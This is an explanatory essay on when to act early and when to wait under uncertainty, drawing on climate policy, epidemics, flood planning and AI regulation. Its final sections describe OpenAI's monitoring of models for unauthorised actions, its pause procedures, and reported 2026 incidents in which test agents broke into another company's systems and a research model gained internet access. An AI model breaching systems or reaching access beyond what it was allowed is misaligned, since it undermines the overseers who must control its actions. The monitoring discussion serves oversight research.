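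In many global scenarios, the world exceeds its temperature limit in the middle of the century and then removes carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. IIASA (2021), an international research institute that develops such scenarios, reports its own researchers' finding that cutting emissions fast enough to stay within the limit required more investment in the short term but led to a larger world economy by 2100, even before counting the climate damage avoided. Because this result comes from models of the economy over eight decades, its direction is more informative than any exact figure. Exceeding the limit also causes some permanent damage, such as the extinction of species, that removing carbon dioxide later can't reverse.

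Delay also causes *lock-in*, in which people buy long-lived equipment that commits them to future emissions unless they scrap it early. Suppose every home in a town has a gas boiler that lasts 20 years, and one in twenty boilers wears out each year. If the town requires every replacement from now on to be an electric heat pump, the last gas boiler will be gone in year 20. The number of boilers falls steadily, so the town burns as much gas in total as it would in ten years at today's rate.

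If the rule begins five years later, the last boiler disappears in year 25 and the town burns 15 years' worth of gas, 50% more than without the delay. To still finish by year 20, the town would have to scrap the quarter of its boilers installed during the delay before they wore out. Economists call equipment that loses its value early a stranded asset. IIASA reports that rapid early cuts in emissions reduce concerns about stranded assets, presumably because owners install less equipment that they would later have to scrap.

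Falling prices can be a reason to wait. If heat pumps get 8 percent cheaper each year, a town that waits five years to buy one will pay 34 percent less than it would today. A single town can count on this saving because its purchases hardly affect the world price. But if the decline depends on manufacturers learning from making and selling heat pumps, and every town waits, the price may not fall at all.

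The savings from waiting for cheaper technology and the emissions locked in by waiting often come from different equipment. An owner whose boiler wears out has to buy a replacement that will last 20 years, so delaying the rule locks in more emissions. Replacing a boiler that has 15 years left, however, means paying today's high price and discarding a machine that still works. The town could therefore apply its rule to replacements immediately and decide about working boilers later.

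How fast prices will fall is uncertain. WRI describes a test of three policy packages for an imaginary country in 1,000 scenarios with different future costs for low-carbon technologies. The future cost of electric vehicles was the most important uncertainty, and policies to increase their sales made the country's emissions in 2050 less uncertain. Acting early on electric vehicles would therefore make the country less dependent on predicting their price correctly.

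### What favours an early start

Starting early prevents more harm when the measure is strong, harm is growing quickly and the measure can stay in force. It prevents less when people would soon have changed their behaviour anyway, because the measure then adds less during the weeks gained by starting early.

Acting early may also let a government use milder measures. Hallett argues that if the restrictions of 16 March 2020 had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. At the least, officials would have had time to see whether the milder restrictions were working. Nobody has shown that those restrictions would have been enough, but a measure that only slows an outbreak still gives officials more time to add a stronger one.

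Weak measures that last can also make the timing of strong ones less critical. Morris and colleagues combined their 28-day measure with a permanent 25 percent reduction in transmission. The permanent reduction added little when the 28-day measure started at the right time, but it made a late start much less harmful because infections grew more slowly during the delay.

*Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a modelling study of the UK, points out that a measure that starts everywhere at once can come too early in some places and too late in others. Di Lauro and colleagues tested this in simulations of nine loosely connected communities. In one simulation, 75 percent of people caught the disease without intervention. If each community started a short measure when its own outbreak reached a set size, the share fell to 63 percent. Starting in all nine at once reduced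 it much less, because some outbreaks were already over and others had hardly begun.

Technological progress can be a reason to act early or to wait, depending on what improves. If doctors are getting better at treating a disease, postponing infections saves lives even when the same number of people eventually fall ill, so an early measure is useful even if it is temporary. If the measure itself is getting cheaper, as with heat pumps, there is more reason to wait. An early measure that only postpones harm is least useful when nothing will improve in the meantime, or when the harm keeps arriving from elsewhere. For example, a town that suppresses an outbreak while its neighbours do nothing may have new cases as soon as it reopens.

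## Weighing action now against waiting for information

The timing studies estimated how much harm an earlier start would have prevented in epidemics that did happen, but officials often have to decide before they know whether there will be any harm to prevent. Suppose a health ministry hears of a new virus abroad and thinks there is a 30 percent chance it spreads easily between people. Ordering a vaccine now would cost $20 million. If the virus spreads, the vaccine would prevent $100 million of damage, and if it doesn't, the order is wasted.

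### The cost-loss rule

If the ministry has only one chance to decide, ordering costs $20 million for certain, and not ordering costs $30 million on average (0.3 × 100). It should order. With p for the probability of harm, C for the cost of acting and L for the avoidable loss, acting is cheaper on average when

pL > C, or p > C/L

Here the threshold is 20 percent, so the ministry should order the vaccine even though the virus will probably turn out to be harmless. L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If the vaccine could prevent only half the damage, the threshold would rise to 40 percent and the ministry should not order it. A low threshold also produces many false alarms, which an official must weigh against missed events when choosing what to watch for.

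### Adding the chance to wait

Now suppose that laboratory tests will show within a month whether the virus spreads easily. The ministry can wait for the result and order only if it has to, but by then a share w of the damage will be unavoidable. There is a 70 percent chance that waiting costs nothing, and a 30 percent chance that the ministry pays for the vaccine and suffers the unavoidable damage as well. In millions of dollars, the average cost of waiting is

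0.3 × (20 + 100w) = 6 + 30w

This is less than 20 as long as w is below about 0.47. If a month's delay makes 40 percent of the damage unavoidable, waiting costs $18 million on average, so the ministry should wait, although under the one-shot rule it would have ordered.

Suppose the manufacturer offers to refund $10 million if the virus proves harmless. Ordering now costs $20 million with probability 0.3 and $10 million with probability 0.7, or $13 million on average. With the refund, waiting is better only if w is below about 0.23.

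| Share of damage that waiting makes unavoidable | Waiting | Ordering now, no refund | Ordering now, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **12** | 20 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 20 | **13** |
| 0.6 | 24 | 20 | **13** |

The figures are average costs in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in each row in bold. At w = 0.4, the refund reverses the decision because it makes half the cost of a mistaken order recoverable. The danger of the virus and the quality of the tests are unchanged.

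If R is the refund, waiting is better when

(1 − p)(C − R) > pwL

The left side is the money that waiting saves, on average, by avoiding an order for a harmless virus. The right side is the average damage that becomes unavoidable during the wait.

### Option value

A ministry that compares ordering now only with never ordering will miss the best choice when w is 0.4 and there is no refund. Arrow and Fisher identified this mistake in their work on irreversible choices, such as turning wild land into a reservoir, which can be postponed but not undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result. The ministry would make this error if it treated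 the virus as a certain loss of $30 million.

Economists call this kind of option value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose the ministry has not ordered, w is 0.4 and there is no refund. Without the tests, its best choice would be never to order, which would cost $30 million on average, compared with $32 million for ordering a month late. With the tests, the average cost falls to $18 million, so the option value is $12 million. Waiting for the tests beats ordering now by only $2 million, because ordering now would cost $20 million on average, $10 million less than never ordering.

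Economists who study business investment reached similar conclusions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) notes that firms usually can't recover what they spend on a project but can often postpone it until they know more about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how it relates to the 1974 work. In this theory, a firm that invests gives up the option to wait, so investing now makes sense only if the project is worth more than its price. Likewise, with w at 0.4 and no refund, ordering the vaccine now is best only if the avoidable loss exceeds about $117 million. At that threshold, the expected loss is $35 million, or 1.75 times the cost of the order.

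The result is less general when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to do it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the chance to learn still favours flexibility if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. It may not when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Option value is a reason to avoid whichever step is harder to undo, so it can favour acting early, although it is often presented as a reason to wait. When a factory owner is deciding whether to install a filter, the difficulty of recovering the money favours waiting, but the pollution may damage a lake permanently, which favours installing the filter at once. If later evidence shows that the pollution was harmless, the owner can switch the filter off, but if the fish die out and later evidence shows that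 they were valuable, nobody can bring them back. The OECD likewise notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

In the condition for waiting, spending that can't be recovered, C − R, favours waiting, and damage that becomes unavoidable, wL, favours acting. An argument for either choice is incomplete without both terms. Someone who says "we can always regulate later" assumes that w is small, and someone who says "we can always repeal the rule" assumes that R is large.

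Both terms are matters of degree. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking how much an effect would fade by itself and how much of it people could reverse if they tried. For the vaccine, the answers would be values of R and w.

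### What information is worth

The *expected value of information* is how much learning something before a decision lowers the decision's average cost. If the ministry could learn the truth about the virus today, it would order only when necessary and pay $6 million on average instead of $20 million, so it should pay up to $14 million for an immediate and perfect test. Information is worth less when mistakes are cheaper to correct. With the refund, for example, the best choice without a test costs $13 million, so the test is worth only $7 million.

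Without the refund, a perfect answer that takes a month is worth $(14 − 30w) million, which falls to zero at the same limit of w = 0.47. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision. They also differ here, since at w = 0.4 the option value is $12 million and the value of information is $2 million.

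Real tests make errors. Suppose the laboratory detects 80 percent of viruses that spread easily and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that don't. The ministry would order in 31 percent of cases and be caught unprepared in 6 percent. An immediate result would bring its average cost to $12.2 million, making the test worth $7.8 million. But if the result takes a month and w is 0.4, the average cost rises to $21.8 million. Ordering now is then cheaper than waiting, whereas with a perfect test waiting was cheaper.

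A test can also be informative but have no value for the decision. If it detects only half of the dangerous viruses and wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones, a negative result still leaves a 21 percent chance that the virus is dangerous. That is above the 20 percent threshold, so the ministry would place the order regardless of the result.

### Preparing now and revising later

Suppose the ministry can, as a third choice, pay $5 million to reserve factory space, so that a later order arrives sooner and only 10 percent of the damage becomes unavoidable instead of 40 percent. The average cost is then 5 + 0.3 × (20 + 10) = $14 million, compared with $18 million for waiting without a reservation and $20 million for ordering now without a refund. The reservation would be worth buying at any price up to $9 million.

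Governments can change how fast they cut emissions as they learn more. *Adjusting 1.5 degree C climate change mitigation pathways* (Gambhir, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study with the DICE model in which policymakers repeatedly adjusted their efforts to the warming they observed. This strategy avoided overspending if the climate proved less sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected, and underspending if it proved more sensitive.

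Gambhir and colleagues used a more detailed model of the energy system to find the cheapest way to emit no more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, a limit that gave an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. They then introduced bad news in 2025 or 2030, such as a budget of only 400 billion tonnes, or the discovery that carbon capture could expand by only 3 percent a year instead of 20 percent. They used the model again to find the cheapest way to continue from there, given the investments already made.

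The target usually remained within reach in the model, but the later cuts had to be much steeper. When the budget shrank in 2025 and growth in carbon capture, carbon removal, wind and solar power was also slower, emissions had to fall by 2.8 billion tonnes a year until 2030, compared with 0.8 billion in the original plan. Emissions fell by about 2 billion tonnes in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. By 2050, cutting emissions cost four to five times as much as in the plan without bad news.

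These results show how expensive it can be to revise a plan that is best only if its assumptions hold. The study doesn't establish whether faster cuts from the start would have been worthwhile, because it holds the target fixed and includes no cases where things turn out better than expected. A planner would also have to count the futures in which carbon removal turns out to be cheap and the early cuts cost more than necessary. The steeper paths also depend on preparation, since a country can't suddenly triple its usual rate of wind farm construction without factories and trained workers.

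Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a similar combination for AI. They want governments to hire technical experts, collect information about AI systems and create flexible legal powers now, but hold back detailed rules until the need for them is clear. They argue that building this capacity takes years, and that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to change existing regulations. In the example's terms, they think preparation greatly lowers w, while early rules have a small R. But preparation and regulation are less distinct than they suggest, because collecting information puts some burden on companies, and an agency with flexible powers may use them too early.

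### Delaying a technology whose harms are unknown

Intervening early in a new technology often means limiting its use, so people forgo some of its benefits. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether the danger is real, but each year without a disaster is weak evidence that it isn't.

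If μ0 is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous and λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself, the probability after t years without a disaster is

μ(t) = μ0·exp(−λt) / (μ0·exp(−λt) + 1 − μ0)

In the paper's example, μ0 is 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The best policy starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, moves slowly at first and usually speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8 percent.

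The model's surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly has two causes. First, damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth in the technology also means faster growth in damage. Second, at the model's 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount, so avoiding lock-in matters far more than a few years of lost benefits.

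This makes the example very sensitive to the discount rate. If the rate is 5 percent and everything else stays the same, their formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the faster technology now reaches every sector sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the inputs are hugely uncertain, and the direction of their argument is more useful than the figures of 40 or 60 years.

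#### Learning by using

In their model, society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about wild land, and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called it independent learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms of AI appear only when many people use it. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it can't easily show what happens to schools once every pupil has one.

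His model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 20 in each period but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 100 in each. Without learning, it loses 10 a period on average, so nobody should use it. But suppose that using it for one period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can then stop. If second-period benefits count for 90 percent as much as first-period ones, the trial loses an average of 10 now and gains an average of 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 = 12.6 later, so it is worthwhile. If people can't stop, full adoption loses 19 on average.

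Gans compares the best amount of early use of a technology with what would be best if nobody could learn anything more about it. In his terms, an optimist would adopt the technology on present evidence and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can stop using it | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | More early use | Less for an optimist; more for a pessimist, unless the outlook is too poor |
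| In the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

The disagreement about delay is partly a disagreement about how harms come to light. Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which governments can often observe and respond to. Learning by use works poorly for harms so large that the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. It also works poorly for slow harms, since giving chatbots to twice as many pupils doesn't reveal the effects of ten years' use any sooner.

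#### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning, while their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) covered only learning through development. In the new model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, such as an AI system, and can't reverse the scaling. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

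One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm can choose any scale up to that limit. For example, the regulator might allow a scale of 10 this year, then raise the limit to 30 next year if no harm appears, or leave it at 10 if the evidence is worrying.

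They prove that no rule gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much it likes risk. A firm that stays below the limit must see some reason for caution, and because the firm is bolder than society, any reason strong enough to restrain it would also be strong enough for society. Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

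The guarantee holds for a single firm facing a limit it cannot evade. Competition from foreign firms could change the best limit, because holding one firm back would then not hold back the technology. The regulator also needs a starting estimate of the danger, and regulators with different estimates would set different limits. Despite these restrictions, the model answers a common objection to slowing a technology by showing that officials who know less than the companies they regulate can still set a useful maximum, as long as companies remain free to go slower.

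### Are the costs of acting early and late asymmetric?

A common argument for early action is that acting too late is far worse than acting too early. Sarma and colleagues make this comparison for AI. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent downside of preparing early is that governments trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, and these are useful anyway.

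Critics of early action reply that money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These losses attract less attention than a visible disaster because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

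The two sides can both be right, because they are largely discussing different interventions. The first considers the downsides of preparation, much of which stays useful even if the danger doesn't appear. The second considers mostly the downsides of restrictions, which may not stay useful in that case. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful across many futures. For dangerous capabilities, they think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because responding late would be much worse than building testing facilities too soon.

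Even when the avoidable loss is much larger than the cost of acting, the decision depends on how likely the loss is. The ministry's avoidable loss is five times the cost of the vaccine, so ordering is worthwhile on average only if the virus has more than a 20 percent chance of spreading. If the chance were only 10 percent, ordering would cost more on average than it saved.

#### Catastrophic losses

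If the avoidable loss is $100 billion instead of $100 million, the probability threshold for a $20 million measure falls from 20 percent to 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. The rule is still correct, but it is harder to apply. Forecasters may be able to tell a 10 percent chance from a 30 percent chance, but few can show that a danger is above or below one in 5,000.

Winter and Bullock go further, saying that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparing for transformative AI, and that a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. By the cost-loss rule, a measure with a 5 percent chance of working is worth at most a twentieth of the loss it would prevent. That could be an enormous sum if the measure would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might be small if the measure would have only "some" effect.

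Treating the loss as infinite makes the rule useless for choosing between measures, because it would justify any measure with the slightest chance of helping, however large its drawbacks. It also ignores the chance that a measure makes a catastrophe more likely. As Winter and Bullock themselves point out, powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could also risk catastrophe.

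A cautious person may also care about the largest possible loss, which an average can hide. At w = 0.4, waiting costs the ministry either nothing or $60 million, while ordering without a refund always costs $20 million. A ministry with a small reserve might reasonably pay an extra $2 million on average to rule out the $60 million loss. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out this kind of caution, although they note that it can strongly affect how much risk to accept in return for growth.

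#### Later losses and other people's losses

Discounting can reverse the decision when the harm is far in the future. Suppose that spending $20 million today would prevent a $100 million loss in 30 years that has a 30 percent chance of happening otherwise. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the expected loss is worth about $22 million today, so the spending is justified. At 5 percent, it is worth about $7 million, so the spending is not justified.

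The decision-maker may also not bear the whole loss. A company that would bear only half of the $100 million loss faces an expected loss of $15 million and won't spend $20 million to prevent it, though society would gain if it did. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly for this reason. Firms may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

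In the model, a tax on each sector equal to the harm its firms ignore would correct this. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt the technology first. If officials don't know enough to tax each sector separately, they can still improve the result by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

Officials can also have a reason to act too early, if they would be blamed for a disaster but pay none of the cost of complying with a rule. Winter and Bullock prefer preparation partly because taxpayers would pay for it instead of innovators, which may be a fairer way to share the cost but doesn't eliminate it.

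### When waiting teaches nothing

If the ministry will know no more in a month than it does today, ordering now is best. It costs $20 million, compared with an average of $32 million for ordering later at w = 0.4 and $30 million for never ordering. If the chance of harm were 15 percent, never ordering would be best, at $15 million. Either way, the ministry has no reason to decide later unless the measure itself will become cheaper or better, as heat pumps might.

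Someone who proposes waiting should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and which result would change their decision. Saying "more research is needed" specifies none of these. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may go on disagreeing about AI until events settle the question, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait until it is too late to prepare.

The same test applies to proposals to delay a technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the best timing for a pause in AI development, but such a pause gains nothing if nobody uses it to study or reduce the risks. Gans therefore recommends that any policy of delay include measures to ensure that this learning happens.

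## Choosing an indicator and a threshold for action

The owners of the damp ceiling agreed to call a roofer once the patch was wider than a dinner plate. That gives them an indicator, a threshold and an action, but they haven't decided who will measure the patch and make the call, or found out how long a roofer takes to come. If every roofer in town is busy for six weeks, and the ceiling could fall four weeks after the patch reaches that width, the threshold is too high, however carefully they watch the patch.

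A complete trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, enough lead time, an action prepared in advance, and a person who must take it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one with all five. OpenAI monitors its AI models for unauthorised actions during training and testing. The indicator comes from automated detectors, which inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The threshold is a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and then pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity.

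When in doubt, then, the teams have to act. That rule suits a pause because a pause is easy to undo, though a false alarm wastes some time. However, up to an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause, so the alarm offers little protection against anything a model can finish in minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

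The indicator has to change early enough to be useful. Deaths are easier to count than infections in an epidemic, but they come later. If deaths follow infections by three weeks and infections double every week, the outbreak is already eight times as large as it was when the people dying today were infected.

### Deriving the threshold from the lead time

The lead time is the time between a trigger's firing and the moment after which the action would come too late, so it must be at least as long as the response takes. If an indicator doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the threshold follows by working backwards from the critical level, at which the response must be complete:

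threshold = critical level × 2^(−L/D)

In the notation of the model of growing harm, the trigger must be set at exp(−rL) times the critical level. If a response takes 12 months, the trigger must be one eighth of the critical level when the indicator doubles every four months, and about three tenths when it doubles every seven.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave these two doubling times for the length of task that AI systems can complete, seven months for the older pace and four months for the recent one. The table shows where the trigger would have to be set for responses that take different amounts of time.

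| Time the response takes | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of the critical level | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 16 months | 6% | 21% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose a government sets its trigger at three tenths of the critical level because it expects the indicator to double every seven months, but it actually doubles every four. The indicator then reaches the critical level less than seven months after the trigger fires. The response is ready five months late, when the indicator is at 2.4 times the critical level. If the government instead sets its trigger for a four-month doubling time and the indicator takes seven months to double, the response is ready nine months early. Which error is worse depends on what early action costs, but a government that can't tell which pace will continue has a reason to plan for the faster one.

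The response time should include any delay before the response begins. If the government tests AI systems every three months, one may cross the threshold the day after a test, and officials may then need a month to decide what to do. A 12-month response then takes 16 months, and at the faster pace the trigger drops from one eighth to one sixteenth. If the tests also capture only half of a system's real ability, the trigger must drop again, to one thirty-second. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' rules for dangerous capabilities, finds that these rules commonly address both problems by setting timetables for testing and stating an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in the tests.

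A practical advantage of a low threshold is that people may still be able to measure it. Suppose the critical level is reached when an AI system can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the response takes 12 months, the trigger would be 20 hours on the faster trend and 49 hours on the slower one. But METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A government relying on those measurements could set the trigger at 16 hours instead, leaving 13 months to respond on the faster trend and 23 on the slower. Both are long enough, but the government would act earlier than necessary if growth is slow.

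This assumes a steady doubling time. If growth is superexponential, so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, about 3.4 doublings fit into a year instead of three. The trigger for a 12-month response then falls to just under a tenth of the critical level.

### Misses and false alarms

Lowering a threshold gives more time to act but makes false alarms more common. Suppose 10 harmful events occur in 100 months. Each action costs 10 units, and each event causes 100 units of damage if nobody acts, so never acting results in 1,000 units of damage.

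A strict trigger catches 80 percent of the events and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the 90 quiet periods. Acting on it prevents 60 percent of the damage from an event. A looser trigger catches 95 percent of the events but gives a false alarm in 30 percent of the quiet periods. It also fires earlier, which may make the action more effective.

| | Strict trigger, 60% prevented | Looser trigger, 60% prevented | Looser trigger, 80% prevented |
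|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Cost of acting | 170 | 365 | 365 |
| Damage from missed events | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining damage from caught events | 320 | 380 | 190 |
| Total | 690 | 795 | 605 |

If the earlier warning doesn't make the action more effective, the strict trigger is better. The looser one adds 19.5 alarms, of which only 1.5 are real. Acting on all of them costs 195 and prevents 90 of damage. Under the cost-loss rule, an alarm justifies the action only if the chance of an event is above 10/60, or about 17 percent. Among the extra alarms, that chance is about 8 percent.

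If q is the share of damage prevented, the looser trigger has a total cost of 1,365 − 950q, which makes it cheaper than the strict trigger when q is above 71 percent. Almost all of the saving comes from the eight events that the strict trigger would also have caught, because people have longer to prepare for them. Someone choosing between the two therefore needs to know how much more the action achieves when it starts earlier, which hit rates alone don't measure.

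Even the strict trigger gives more false alarms than real ones, nine to eight. If events were rarer, with only one in 100 periods, the same trigger would fire about 11 times and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Using it would cost 159 on average, compared with 100 for never acting, and it would pay off only if an event did more than about 223 of damage. For rare dangers, a trigger needs either a very low false-alarm rate or a very large loss to prevent.

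Splitting the action into two steps can help. Suppose the looser signal triggers only a preparatory step that costs 2, and the strict signal triggers the full action, which costs 10. If the preparation raises the share of damage prevented from 60 to 80 percent, the total is 603, slightly better than the best column in the table, because most false alarms now cost 2 instead of 10.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

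Planners of long-lived infrastructure often need several triggers in sequence. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes an approach called *adaptive pathways*. Planners list the available measures and estimate the conditions under which each would stop working well enough. They then map which measures could follow which, and choose indicators that show when the next change is approaching. A measure that blocks every later option scores badly even if it is the cheapest today.

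The UK's Environment Agency adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods in this way. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, will eventually be inadequate as the sea rises, but nobody knows in which decade. The plan keeps several options open for the end of the century, such as upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream. The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and land development, and reviews the plan regularly.

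Sea level doesn't double every few months, so the lead-time rule uses subtraction instead of a ratio. The threshold is the critical level minus the rate of rise multiplied by the response time. Suppose the barrier must be replaced once the sea has risen by 80 centimetres, and planning and construction take 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, work must start when the rise reaches 65 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it must start at 50 centimetres. A faster rise brings the decision forward both because the sea reaches any given level sooner and because the threshold is lower.

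The Agency's ten-year update in 2023 changed some of the plan's dates. The Agency now wants the defences upstream of the barrier raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than it first planned, because rising seas would otherwise force the barrier to close too often to remain reliable. It intends to choose the option for the end of the century by 2040 and have it in place by 2070. The reviews have therefore changed the timetable of a real plan, which many strategies described as adaptive never do. A harder test will come around 2040, when someone has to commit billions of pounds on the basis of an indicator.

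### Paying people before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have more experience with triggers that lead directly to spending. In *anticipatory action*, an agency agrees in advance which forecast will release money, how much, and to whom. The aim is to reach people while they can still move their animals, store food or leave.

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) used such a trigger on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, with two stages like the split action in the example. WFP began preparations after a forecast about ten days ahead and released the payments after a second forecast about five days ahead. More than 23,000 households received 4,500 taka each (about $53) through their mobile phones, most of them shortly before the worst of the flood.

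Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, surveyed recipients about three months later and compared them with similar households that had missed the payment, largely for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They were also more likely to have evacuated people and livestock. They lost fewer assets, did less high-cost borrowing and were still eating better when surveyed.

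The payments weren't assigned at random, so households with a working mobile account may have differed from the others in ways that also helped them through the flood. For choosing a trigger, a more important limit is that the comparison group received no payment from the programme. The study gives good reason to think that $53 helps a poor family in a flood, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood instead of after it, and so how much q in the earlier example rises with an earlier start.

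Later trials addressed this by randomly assigning communities to receive the same cash before or after a flood. In north-east Nigeria, researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute and their partners found that households paid early took more precautions and relied less on harmful ways of coping, such as selling productive assets. In a similar WFP trial in Nepal in 2022, households paid early were better off at first, but most of the advantage faded once the others had received their money. Early payment seems to help people take steps that are only possible before a flood and to spare them some hardship during it, but its lasting effect looks smaller than the Bangladesh figures might suggest.

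If an early payment is only slightly better than a late one, an agency with a fixed budget should set a threshold that produces few false alarms, because each one uses up money it could have spent after a real flood. Still, a false alarm wastes less here than in most fields, since the money goes to poor households that can use it in any month.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers have adopted triggers for dangerous capabilities, which Karnofsky (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying deployment if necessary. METR's comparison of developers' policies finds that they also commonly include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

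A conditional promise like this can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help attack a power grid loses little by agreeing to restrictions that apply only if a test shows that it can, while someone who expects that ability next year gets a commitment today. The developer can put off paying for the safeguards until there is evidence that they are needed, as long as they can be ready in time.

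OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. At the Critical threshold, safeguards must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework also calls for a halt to further development until safeguards that meet the Critical standard are specified, which is a weaker condition than having them built and tested.

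A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached the Critical threshold that summer with Astra.

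| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Agents in an OpenAI cyber test break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restricts how its research models can run code, and pauses some training for two weeks. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on it that does not meet stricter security controls. |
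| 18 August | Its largest planned training run of this kind is still on hold. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run. |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical and judges the safeguards good enough for release. |
| 20 September | It pauses training of its most capable models after a research model gains limited access to the internet. |
| 1 October | Training resumes. |

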